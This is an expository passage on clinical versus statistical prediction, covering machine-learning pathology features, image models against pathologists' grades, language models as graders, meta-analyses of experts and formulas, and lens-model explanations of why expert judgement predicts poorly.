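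Three pathologists described the ten most informative groups in words. One group consisted partly of out-of-focus regions, which reflect the scanner rather than the patient. The group with the highest risk scores showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The amount of this pattern alone had AUCs of .66 and .68, close to those of the whole network.

People could learn to see the pattern. Two pathologists identified it correctly in 87.0 and 90.5 per cent of 200 patches. Three people without training in tissue pathology scored 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 per cent, so recognising the pattern apparently takes little expertise once somebody has pointed it out.

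Picking out the pattern in a small patch is easier than scoring a whole case. For *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues had two pathologists study examples and then score the slides of 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing the patients' outcomes. The pathologists rated the pattern as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They agreed on whether it was widespread in 90 per cent of cases, with a kappa of .69. This is much higher than the .23 to .28 that earlier studies found for tumour invasion of small vessels, a feature that pathologists routinely report.

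Patients with the widespread pattern died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it, after allowing for stage, with a margin of error from 1.23 to 2.85. Smaller amounts made no visible difference. Only 36 patients died from the cancer itself, so the evidence on those deaths was weaker. In the planned comparison, which grouped "several places" with "widespread", the difference in those deaths could have been due to chance.

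In this study a program found the feature and people scored it, so the roles in Dawes's account were partly reversed. But pathologists had also noticed the pattern, so the study isn't a clean counterexample. A German group described almost the same thing in 2021, the year Wulczyn and colleagues published. They looked for places at the tumour's edge where cancer cells touch fat cells with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two independently developed features and found that they overlap.

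The version that people named has since been tested on more patients. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled seven groups with 5,932 patients in total. Those with the feature died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for stage and other known factors. All the studies were retrospective, and researchers who had helped develop the feature did the pooling. The two definitions still differ on whether finding the pattern in one place is enough. The German rule counts a single gland touching fat, but the Italian pathologists saw no extra risk in patients with the pattern in only one place. There were only 26 such patients, too few to settle the question.

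Much of what networks find in bowel cancer is already familiar to pathologists. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 analysis of more than 4,000 patients, reports that high scores are associated with poorly formed glands, spread to the lymph nodes, dead tissue and tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away at the tumour's edge. Contact with fat was also more common among high-risk patients.

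Dawes's claim is therefore too strong if it is about what is possible. A network given only slides and survival times found a useful feature that was not among the standard facts about the disease. But it used data from thousands of patients with known outcomes, and people had to separate the feature from artefacts such as poor focus and define it well enough for another hospital to use.

### Image models against pathologists' grades

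Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare image models with pathologists' grades as predictors of patient outcomes. They mostly use the C-index, which is the share of pairs of patients that a score puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. As with the AUC, .50 is no better than chance.

| Cancer | Outcome | Image model | Pathologists' grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | Recurrence | .735 | .694 |
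| Kidney | Death from the cancer | .743 | .721 |
| Breast | Distant recurrence | .71 | .72 |
| Neuroendocrine tumours | Survival | .65 | .64 |

The kidney figures come from Xiong, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence empowers full-stack histopathological diagnosis and prognosis of renal cell tumor*, who tested their model at a hospital that had supplied none of the training slides. The model put about four more pairs of patients in every hundred in the right order for recurrence than the grade did. Part of that gain may come from the scale, because the grade has only four steps and many pairs tie, while the model gives nearly everyone a different score. The grade also depends almost entirely on the appearance of the nucleoli and leaves out other features that pathologists know are important, such as dead tissue. The stage of the disease, which includes the tumour's size and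 spread, predicted outcomes better than the model did.

*Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification* covers 2,466 postmenopausal women who had not received chemotherapy. The model sorted them into five risk groups and the pathologists sorted them into three grades, yet the two did equally well. The model may still be useful for the roughly half of patients whom pathologists place in the middle grade. Among those patients, its groups differed somewhat in risk, though the evidence was borderline.

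In the study of neuroendocrine tumours, which grow from hormone-producing cells, the program assigned the grades itself. *A Deep Learning Framework for Classification of Neuroendocrine Neoplasm Whole Slide Images* reports nearly equal accuracy overall for the program and the pathologists. Among patients to whom pathologists gave the lowest grade, however, median survival was 10.1 years for the 60 whom the program also graded lowest and 4.2 years for the 20 whom it graded higher. A hospital might therefore learn more from using both grades than from choosing between them.

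Software does somewhat better in prostate cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, a 2026 review, found several studies in which programs that graded or classified tissue predicted long-term outcomes at least as well as expert pathologists or existing risk tools. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, another 2026 review, reports that across cancers the evidence on prognosis is more mixed than the evidence on detecting tumours, and that most of it comes from old cases.

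None of these comparisons repeats Einhorn's, because the pathologists applied a grading system instead of giving an overall opinion of how severe each case was. In breast cancer, that system adds up three scores. A tie between such a sum and a neural network trained on outcomes is encouraging for expert coding, because it suggests that three features people named and scored by eye can hold about as much information on recurrence as a network extracts from the image.

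A high C-index can also have a simple explanation. In *AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification* (2026), Innani, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues tried 77 combinations of image models on slides from 817 patients with brain tumours. The best had a C-index of .771. Patients it rated as high risk had a median survival of 16.6 months, compared with 63.5 months for the rest. But these tumours come in three types with very different outlooks, and within each type the high-risk and low-risk halves did not differ significantly in survival. Once the researchers adjusted for type, grade and age, the score was no longer a significant predictor of survival.

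The brain-tumour model had evidently learned to recognise tumour types, which pathologists and genetic tests already identify. It may also have used the staining of the slides. Slides from one institution had a distinctive colour and clustered among the low-risk cases. Cross-validation could not show whether the model relied on staining, because that institution's patients were in both the training and the test groups. A pathologist who scores named features would be unlikely to treat stain colour as a sign of longer survival.

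### Language models as judges

Software can also replace the expert who gives both the separate scores and the overall rating. Many developers use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to mark written answers. They can ask it for one overall mark, or for answers to several narrower questions and then combine its responses using a rule.

Hashemi and colleagues' *LLM-Rubric* (2024) is an early test of the second approach. It evaluated conversations in which people used an AI system to look for information. People wrote nine questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations. A language model gave a probability for each possible answer to each question, and a small neural network, fitted to ratings from human judges, combined these probabilities. The language model thus took the role of Einhorn's pathologists, scoring features that people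 had chosen so that a fitted formula could combine the scores.

The network predicted a human judge's satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, with a typical error of less than half a point, about half the error of the language model without fitting to human ratings. The improvement does not show how much the separate questions contributed, because fitting alone can reduce this kind of error. For example, if a language model ranked every conversation correctly but always marked one point too high, subtracting one from each mark would remove the error. The network also learned the habits of individual judges, which a single overall mark cannot reflect.

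The human ratings are also opinions rather than later events, so *LLM-Rubric* is closer to Goldberg's models of the psychologists than to Einhorn's formulas. Its network learned to reproduce people's overall verdicts, including any mistakes they share. Forecasting would allow a stricter test. For example, a language model could score the named features of each firm and also estimate the firm's chance of going bankrupt. A researcher could then fit a formula to the scores and outcomes of one set of firms, and compare both kinds of prediction with what happened to another set.

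## What pooled studies show

In a single study, an expert may do better or worse than a formula because of an unusual group of patients, an unusually good judge or luck. A meta-analysis reduces the influence of such accidents. Researchers collect every study that meets stated rules, convert the results to a common scale and average the converted results, which are called effect sizes.

### Experts and formulas in 136 studies

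Grove, Zald and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of experts and formulas, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, in 2000. They looked for studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or something about health, such as a diagnosis, and that compared at least one prediction made by judgement with at least one made by a rule. The rule could be anything from a cut-off on a single test to a computer program. They found 136 such studies, containing 617 comparisons.

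According to Grove and Meehl's early account of the analysis in 1996, it excluded studies in which the expert and the formula made predictions about different people, because one group might have been easier to predict. It also excluded some studies that let experts skip doubtful cases, and those in which each side had information the other lacked. It did include studies in which experts had more information than the formula, as they did in most cases, so a result favoring the formula is more convincing than one favoring the expert.

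On average, statistical combination was about 10 per cent more accurate than expert judgment. Grove and Meehl also counted the studies with a difference large enough to matter in practice, such as 60 per cent correct against 50, or a validity of .57 against .50. By this standard, which they call somewhat arbitrary, the formula was better in 64 studies and the expert in 8, while the other 64 were roughly ties.

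By those counts, the formula was clearly better in 47 per cent of studies and the expert in 6 per cent. The 2000 paper gives ranges of 33 to 47 per cent and 6 to 16 per cent, because the shares depend on how the results are analysed. The average study contained between four and five comparisons, which did not always agree. Grove and Meehl represented each study by its median difference. If a formula were 15 points more accurate than one doctor, 8 points more accurate than a second and 12 points less accurate than a third, the median would be 8 points, which counts as a tie. A different way of summarising the comparisons could make the same study a win for either side. Even with the figures least favourable to formulas, 33 and 16 per cent, formulas were clearly better about twice as often as experts.

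Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to statistical methods when the information included a clinical interview. A vivid impression of the patient may have distracted them from better evidence, but this result compares different studies, whose predictions may also have differed in other ways.

The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl found no concentration in any field or profession, although Dawes and colleagues had thought that the exceptions came mainly from medicine. Grove and Meehl attribute the eight to chance and to the experts' additional information.

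Grove and Meehl would count the ties in favour of formulas too, because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But formulas don't always save money. In the 1990s a commercial computer report on an MMPI profile cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour typically needed 10 to 40 minutes to read the profile, which cost $5 to $20.

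### Clinics, employers and universities

In 2006 the psychologist Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 92 effect sizes from 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, covering 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, the advantage was 13 per cent. The advantage varied with what was being predicted, where the data came from, the type of formula, and how much information the practitioners and formulas each had. The similarity to Grove's 10 per cent is reassuring but probably not independent confirmation, because both teams searched much of the same literature.

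Kuncel and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. They matched the information available to the expert and the formula as closely as they could, and never let the formula use facts that the expert lacked. They also left out formulas whose developers had first searched the sample for the features that predicted best.

The table shows their average validities. The two columns for formulas correct for overfitting in different ways. The first estimates the validity of the best possible weights, which an employer might approach after years of keeping records. The second estimates how well weights from one sample would predict the next group of applicants.

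| Outcome | Samples | Expert judgement | Formula, best weights | Formula, next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic success | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The formula's advantage disappears for advancement and for other academic success on the stricter estimate, but judgement never predicts better than the formula. The last row, which covers faculty evaluations, examinations and completing a degree, rests on very little data. Its figure for judgement comes from 161 students, 38 of them from a 1964 study in which faculty ratings had an exceptional validity of .74. Without that study, the average for judgement would be .38. One of the two remaining samples is the Oregon admissions committee's 23 students.

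### What an average advantage means for one decision

Suppose doctors correctly predict for 60 of 100 patients whether they will return to hospital within a year, and a formula does so for 70. The two methods will agree on many patients, and for those it makes no difference which one the hospital follows. If they disagree on 26 patients, the formula must be right for 18 of them and the doctors for 8. So when the two disagree, the formula is right about two times in three.

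The same ten-point advantage can come from a few disagreements or many. Among 100 patients, if the formula and the doctors disagreed about only 12, the formula would be right in 11 of those cases. If they disagreed about 50, it would be right in 30, so in any one of those cases it would be only slightly more likely to be right than the doctors.

Grove and Meehl argue that averages are relevant even to a unique person, contrary to an old objection. They give the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between two revolvers. One has a live round in one of its six chambers, and the other has live rounds in five. The prisoner would be foolish to think the choice doesn't matter just because the game will never be repeated.

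Kuncel and colleagues say the formula improves prediction of job performance by more than 50 per cent, since .44 is more than one and a half times .28. The effect on hiring decisions is smaller. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants for 30 jobs, and half of the applicants would do the work well. A lottery would pick 15 good workers. If scores and performance follow the usual bell-shaped curves, expert judgement would pick about 19 and the formula about 21. If correct rejections are also counted, expert judgement would classify about 58 of the 100 applicants correctly and the formula about 63.

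In a similar scenario, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that judgement reduces correct hiring decisions by 25 per cent. That figure covers only the good hires that the selection system adds beyond chance. In this example, those fall from about six to about four, while the total number of good workers hired falls only from 21 to 19. For an employer that hires thousands of people, the difference could still be worth a great deal.

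### Whose observations went into the formula?

Many of the formulas in the pooled studies used test results, grades or records that a clerk could copy from a file, so those comparisons, unlike Einhorn's study, do not test whether an expert's observations are worth putting into a formula. The comparison using Wittman's scale did test this, because the scale was built on psychiatrists' impressions. Grove and colleagues found that formulas kept their advantage whatever type of data they combined, but an overall average cannot show how well experts code their observations.

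In the nine academic samples that Kuncel and colleagues analysed, the formulas relied mainly on test scores, grades and questionnaires. In 13 of the 16 workplace samples, the formulas included ratings from interviews or from assessment centres, where assessors score candidates on simulated tasks. The paper lists no features for the other three workplace samples. Most of the 13 formulas also included intelligence or personality tests, which may account for much of their accuracy.

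Three results come closer to Einhorn's. In Borman's 1982 study of 47 trainee military recruiters, the combined ratings from a structured interview and simulated tasks had a validity of .39 for performance in training, compared with .30 for the assessors' overall judgement. In Feltham's 1988 study of 141 people, exercise ratings had a validity of .28 for job performance, compared with .16 for the assessors' group judgement. For performance in training, the sum of one exercise score and peer nominations had a validity of .28, compared with .11 for the assessors.

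These sums gave every rating the same weight, so they lacked the advantage Einhorn's formulas had from being fitted to 100 known survival times. Feltham's assessors had also seen ability-test scores that the sums left out. But the samples are small. If a sum and a judgement correlate .5 with each other, their validities must differ by about .16 for the difference to be significant with 141 people. Only the last result would reach that threshold, and by a small margin.

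Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts can collect information effectively but should leave combining it to a rule. Their averages support using a rule to combine information, but provide little evidence that experts collect it effectively, because the analysis did not compare experts' ratings with other ways of obtaining the same information.

Experts' overall judgments are sometimes more informative than the pathologists' were. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which an assessor examined one candidate by several methods and then judged their suitability for a job. The assessors' recommendations were useful predictors of job performance. The analysis tested whether such recommendations predict performance at all, so it does not contradict the finding that a rule predicts better.

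### Poor studies and stricter ones

Pooling studies does not correct flaws in their design. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) examined nine reviews that had favoured structured methods for predicting crime and violence. None of the reviews had directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgement. Of the 46 original studies of judgement that the reviews drew on, two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89 per cent had serious flaws. Many recorded no predictions and instead used decisions such as whether to release a prisoner. Those decisions don't always reflect a prediction, since a parole board may keep someone in prison because the crime was terrible, even if it thinks the person is unlikely to commit another.

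The same research group then carried out the stricter review it had called for, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). The group registered its plan in advance and included only studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgement. The review covers 31 studies, 169 effect sizes and 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than judgement did, even after adjustment for the studies' risk of bias. The objection about quality was justified, but the better evidence supported the same conclusion.

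This finding does not isolate the benefit of adding up scores, because a risk assessment tool also specifies which factors to consider and how to rate them, guidance that unaided assessors lack. With some tools, assessors rate the listed factors and then reach their own verdict instead of using a total. An earlier dissertation pooled 44 samples that compared such verdicts with the results of fixed formulas and found no clear advantage for either. Much of the benefit in this field may therefore come from the list of factors, which would make these assessors unlike Einhorn's pathologists.

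Newer evidence from medicine is less favourable to formulas. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies on predicting patient outcomes. The median AUC was .73 for statistical models and .71 for clinicians. In 124 direct comparisons, the models did better in 31, the clinicians did better in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference. These comparisons came from only 29 studies, so they are not 124 independent tests, and 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. Still, they do not support the idea that a formula will usually rank patients by risk better than their doctor does.

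The models did better on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, though only four studies compared it. If a doctor gives patients a 40 per cent risk of death and only 20 per cent of them die, the estimates are badly calibrated, even if the doctor correctly ranks patients by risk. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a review of 34 studies with 33,657 patients, found that surgeons were good at telling which patients were more likely to die but consistently overestimated the risk. Scoring tools generally did better than the surgeons, and tools that included the surgeon's judgement did best.

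### Weak judges and missing studies

The judges in Grove's analysis ranged from people with no experience to highly trained medical specialists, and neither experience nor training made much difference to how they compared with formulas. The experts in Kuncel's studies knew the jobs and organisations concerned. Both facts make it less likely that researchers chose experts who were easy to beat.

The conditions in which people make judgments can matter more than their credentials. Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 review describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as a widely used commercial tool. But after each of their 50 predictions, they learned whether they had been right, and working clinicians almost never get such feedback. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test without it, the tools did significantly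 better than people.

An individual clinician may claim to be better than the average judge in these studies. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which only one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who claims to be one of them needs a record of past predictions to prove it.

Publication bias arises when studies with unwelcome results go unpublished. Grove's analysis covered only published work, so it could have missed some experts' successes. It counted 64 studies that favoured formulas and 8 that favoured experts, so evening the count would take 56 missing studies that favoured experts and none that favoured formulas. Kuncel's analysis offers a partial check, because at least nine of its 25 samples came from dissertations, theses or private communications. The formula had the higher validity in all nine, although four of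 those figures had no correction for overfitting.

Even an unbiased average may not apply to a particular clinic. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula 20 per cent more accurate than clinicians elsewhere could lose 10 per cent in a new clinic and still be ahead. But the programs for diagnosing abdominal pain lost far more than that when they were moved from Leeds to Scotland, and became less accurate than the doctors. Grove and Meehl also make a practical suggestion that is safer than relying on this arithmetic, which is to have a trainee or clerk record the formula's hits and misses alongside the clinicians' and compare them after a few hundred cases.

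## Why the parts can predict when the whole does not

A judge can observe a case well and still predict badly, and the lens model separates the ways this can happen. The psychologist Egon Brunswik set out the idea in 1952, picturing the features of a case as a lens between the judge and the outcome. Both a patient's survival and a pathologist's rating are related to the cells and fibres on a slide, but possibly in different ways. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, trace the model's use in clinical judgement to a 1955 paper by Kenneth Hammond. The lens model equation followed in 1964.

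### The lens model equation

Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same features. One sum predicts the outcome, as Einhorn's formulas did, and the other reproduces the judge's ratings, as Goldberg's models did. The judge's validity, r, is then

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

| Term | What it measures | How researchers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Re | How predictable the outcome is from the features | Correlation between the outcomes and the sum that best predicts them |
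| Rs | How consistently the judge uses the features | Correlation between the ratings and the sum that best reproduces them |
| G | How well the judge's weights match the right ones | Correlation between the two sums |
| C | Valid knowledge outside the weighted sum | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained |

The equation has two terms because regression splits both the ratings and the outcomes into two parts. Each rating is a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder, the residual judgement, and each outcome divides in the same way. The two sums may correlate with each other, and so may the two remainders. A remainder cannot correlate with either sum, because regression leaves it uncorrelated with every feature. The correlation between ratings and outcomes is therefore one term for the sums plus one for the remainders.

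Suppose an interviewer's scores, properly weighted, would correlate .40 with job performance. The interviewer's overall ratings have an Rs of .70 and a G of .60, and the interviewer knows nothing useful beyond the scores, so C is 0. The validity of the ratings is .60 × .40 × .70, or .17. A model of the interviewer applies the same weights consistently, which raises Rs to 1 and the validity to .24. A formula fitted to outcomes also corrects the weights and reaches .40. Poor weights therefore lower the validity by .16, and inconsistency lowers it by a further .07.

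A little outside knowledge would make the interviewer as accurate as the model. If C were .11 instead of 0, the second half of the equation would add .07, which is the difference between the two.

This interviewer is worse than most judges researchers have studied. Across about 250 tasks, Hogarth and Karelaia found that G and Rs both averaged about .80, so a typical judge loses about a fifth of the available accuracy to poor weights and about a fifth of the rest to inconsistency.

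### Where three groups of judges lost accuracy

Three of the examples described earlier lost accuracy at different stages. The table gives the validity of a formula fitted to outcomes, of models of the judges, and of the judges themselves. The first two formula figures come from cases not used to fit the formula.

| Judges | Fitted formula | Model of the judge | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists reading MMPI profiles | .46 | .31 | .28 |
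| Students predicting grades at Illinois | .57 | .50 | .33 |
| Pathologists rating Hodgkin's disease | "Modest" | −.01 | .00 |

The psychologists' main problem was their weights. Dividing .31 by .46 gives a G of about .67. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, reports that a typical psychologist's ratings had a squared correlation of .58 with a model of them, which makes Rs about .76. The first half of the equation then comes to .24. The psychologists reached .28, and a C of about .08 would supply the other .04. Goldberg found the same value, on average, when he measured the psychologists' residual judgement directly. Copying the psychologists gained only .03 because the model removed their inconsistency but also discarded their small amount of extra knowledge and kept their poor weights.

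The Illinois judges, who were students, lost more accuracy to inconsistency. According to *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, models of these judges had a validity .17 higher than the judges themselves, or about .50, which is only .07 below the fitted formula. The students seem to have had a reasonable idea of what mattered but applied it inconsistently.

The same analysis includes a test of whether a model of Einhorn's pathologists could have predicted survival. Kaufmann and colleagues give the pathologists' average validity as −.001, and the models' average was .01 lower, so modeling the pathologists would not have improved the predictions.

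### Why the pathologists were not merely inconsistent

A judge's validity falls in proportion to Rs, so inconsistency can bring it to zero only if the ratings have almost nothing to do with the features. If the interviewer's weights were perfectly matched, Rs would have to fall below about .12 before validity dropped under .05. The lowest Rs that Karelaia and Hogarth found in 250 tasks was .29, which would give the interviewer a validity of .12.

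Einhorn's features were only modestly related to survival, so a pathologist who weighted them well but inconsistently might have had a validity too small to tell from zero. A model of that pathologist would have kept the good weights and removed the inconsistency, and it would have predicted survival about as well as Einhorn's formulas did, but the models of the actual pathologists did not predict survival.

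That result also counts against another explanation, that the pathologists weighted the scores sensibly but misleading impressions from elsewhere on the slide offset those weights. Such impressions would make C negative. In the interviewer's case, a C of −.26 would exactly cancel the first half of the equation. But a model built only from the nine scores would leave out most of the pathologists' other impressions, so if this explanation were right, the model should again have predicted survival. The problem must be mainly in G, the match between the pathologists' weights and the right ones.

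Misjudging how much each feature matters is too small a mistake to bring G near zero. The made-up pathologist from earlier gave lymphocytes and Reed-Sternberg cells equal weight when lymphocytes should have counted four times as much. If the two scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out, G is still .86. If they correlate −.5, which is closer to what Lukes saw on real slides, G rises to .94. This is another example of the flat maximum, which holds only when the pathologist gets the direction of each feature's effect right.

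The pathologists must therefore have relied mostly on features that had little to do with survival, or have mistaken some good signs for bad ones. If two unrelated features matter equally and a judge reverses one of them, G is exactly zero. The pathologists could plausibly have reversed fibrous tissue, since its meaning depended on its arrangement, but this is a guess because the published summaries do not list their weights for each feature.

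The −.01 is also an average for three pathologists, with a margin of error of about ±.14. If the nine features could predict survival with a correlation of .30, the pathologists' true G might have been as high as .43. That would still be well below the average of .68 that Karelaia and Hogarth report for experts.

The lens analysis suggests that the pathologists lacked knowledge of how several of the features related to survival, rather than being limited by how much a person can hold in mind. This differs from Dawes's view that they knew what to look for but not how to combine it. They could still recognise and score the features, and Einhorn's regression used the records of 100 patients to estimate how those features related to survival.

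### Random weights in hiring

The strongest evidence for inconsistency comes from hiring. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used a consulting firm's records of 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates assessed the candidates through interviews, group discussions, simulated office work and tests. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance. As in Einhorn's study, the experts who scored the parts also judged the whole.

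Yu and Kuncel had a computer draw seven random positive weights and apply the same weights to every candidate's dimension ratings. They repeated this 10,000 times. They then ran a second simulation in which the computer drew new weights for each candidate, like an assessor who changes their mind about what matters from one candidate to the next. The table gives the validities, with averages for the random weights.

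| | Financial company | Retailer, first group | Retailer, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Same random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Weights fitted to the same candidates | .25 | .40 | .30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate in a run predicted better than the assessors in 77 per cent of runs at the financial company and in every run for both groups at the retailer. Random weights that changed with each candidate usually predicted worse than the assessors, but they predicted better in 22 per cent of runs for the retailer's second group. The fitted weights were not cross-validated. At the financial company, the usual correction for chance lowers their validity from .25 to about .18, which is no better than that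 of equal weights.

Yu and Kuncel conclude that applying weights consistently matters more than choosing them well. Their simulation supports this as long as the weights have the right direction, which was guaranteed by making them all positive. It is less certain that the assessors' problem was inconsistency, because the study did not measure their Rs. Assessors who were consistently influenced by something irrelevant, such as a candidate's charm, would also have predicted worse than random weights.

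The 26 assessors at the financial company saw about nine candidates each, too few for Yu and Kuncel to study each assessor separately. Pooling the ratings can make them look inconsistent even if every assessor follows their own rules perfectly, because one may be strict and another generous. Inconsistency within or between assessors harms the employer, which has to compare candidates whom different people assessed, but coaching each assessor to be steadier would not fix the differences between them.

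In the simulation, drawing new weights for every candidate cut the validity roughly in half. That is about as inconsistent as a judge can be while still treating every good score as a good sign. Yet in the retailer's two groups, even the worst of the 10,000 runs had a validity that was still positive, at .05. Changeable weights alone therefore don't explain Einhorn's result.

### Experience that cannot correct the judge

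Pathologists who had seen how their patients fared might have corrected their weights. In 1978, six years after the Hodgkin's study, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people remain confident in judgements that predict badly. They pointed out that people usually make judgements to choose between actions, and that the choice affects what they find out later. People also have trouble looking for evidence that would prove them wrong. Einhorn and Hogarth therefore explained confidence by how often a judge's experience seems to confirm or contradict the judgement, and how much each instance matters to the judge.

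Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would do a job well, and a manager picks 30 of them on a worthless hunch. About 24 of those hired will succeed. The manager will remember being right four times in five, and never learn that the rejected applicants would have done just as well. The Pennsylvania parole board was in a similar position. Most of its parolees succeeded, so its members could go on mistakenly relying on prison conduct for years.

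The pathologists probably saw very few outcomes of any kind and had no misleading successes to remember. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude from the research that invalid probability judgements are common where experts lack background data or feedback on outcomes. This agrees with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. It also fits a G near zero better than it fits inconsistency, because people can apply a rule consistently without ever finding out whether it is right.

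Weather forecasters, unlike Einhorn's pathologists, learn the next day whether they were right. Karelaia and Hogarth call the pathologists' performance "abysmal" and that of the forecasters in a 1997 study "incredibly accurate". Models of those forecasters predicted no better than the forecasters themselves. Feedback doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because tomorrow's temperature is also much easier to predict than a patient's survival.

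Like Rorer and Goldberg's experiment, other experiments suggest that people learn less from outcomes alone than one might expect. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled studies in which people practised a prediction task, making about 100 judgements on average. Validity rose from .41 to about .59, but telling people the outcome after each judgement made no detectable difference to how much they improved. Information about how the features related to the outcome helped them weight the features better and more consistently.

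A single outcome is hard to learn from because it depends partly on chance. A pathologist who hears that a patient with plentiful lymphocytes died within a year cannot tell whether to change the weight on lymphocytes or attribute the death to chance. A summary of 100 patients would be much clearer. The lack of feedback explains how the pathologists could keep the wrong weights throughout their careers, but telling them when each patient died might not have been enough to correct them.

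### Rules in which one feature changes another

A third explanation is that experts use configural rules, in which the effect of one feature depends on the level of another, instead of adding features up. For example, an admissions tutor might consider applicants only if both their grades and their test scores are good, so an excellent test score would not help an applicant with poor grades. In *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, Camerer and Johnson (1991) asked how experts can "know so much and predict so badly". Their answer, as Hambrick (1998) summarises it, is that experts rely on configural rules.

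Such rules are attractive because they are easier to use than a weighted sum. A tutor needs only rough cut-offs and doesn't have to decide how many points on a test make up for a weak grade. The rules also fit easily into stories. In one of Camerer and Johnson's examples, a woman hallucinates a raven beside her husband's head and says that it reminds her of Poe's poem. A psychologist infers that she has a fantasy that she will die or leave her husband, like Lenore in the poem. The inference depends on the raven and the poem together, and it would be hard to give either one a weight.

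Six features can also form 15 pairs, and Einhorn's nine could form 36, so an expert can nearly always find a combination that accounts for a surprising case. Applying that combination to other cases can cause errors, because the expert has overfitted it mentally, often to a single example.

Experts do use such rules. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth prospects of shares from 11 factors, and found substantial configural judgement in both. Meehl's judges also used such a rule, giving extra weight to the most disturbed MMPI scores. Ganzach found that the 13 staff psychologists among them did this more than the 16 trainees. In an earlier study by Ganzach, experienced social workers judging cases of possible child abuse instead gave extra weight to a family's strengths. Ganzach attributes the difference to training, since clinical psychology then concentrated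 on illness and social work on the resources a family could draw on. If so, experts may take these rules from their profession's theories rather than from outcomes.

It is much less clear that the rules make experts inaccurate. The staff psychologists and the trainees had almost the same validity, .285 and .281. Allowing for the extra weight on disturbed scores explained only about one more percentage point of the variation in a typical psychologist's ratings, far too little to account for their loss of accuracy. Ganzach looked for the same pattern in the hospital diagnoses, using all 11 scales, and found no significant result, though a narrower version later improved a formula slightly.

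In the lens model, it is hard to tell a configural rule from carelessness. Rs measures how well a weighted sum reproduces a judge's ratings, so a judge who follows a configural rule perfectly can get as low an Rs as one who guesses. Having judges rate some cases twice would help distinguish them, because the rule-follower would give the same answer both times.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts had a somewhat higher Rs than novices, once they allowed for differences between the tasks. It should have been lower if complicated rules were the main reason experts predict badly. Experts' C averaged .17, compared with .03 for novices, so some of what a weighted sum misses in experts' judgements helps them predict. With the experts' average figures, the second half of the equation adds about .06 to their validity. That may be why models improve on experts so little. In *The Success of Linear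 Bootstrapping Models*, the average gain was .03 for experts and .12 for novices, though the margins of error overlap.

Other psychologists doubt that people can work out such combinations deliberately. Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008), in *Information integration in multiple cue judgment*, cite considerable evidence that people add cues together one at a time. They propose that people handle more complicated relations by comparing a new case with similar ones they remember. An experienced loan officer could compare a new firm with past ones whose fate is known. A pathologist may remember thousands of slides, but cannot use them to predict survival without knowing how long the patients lived.
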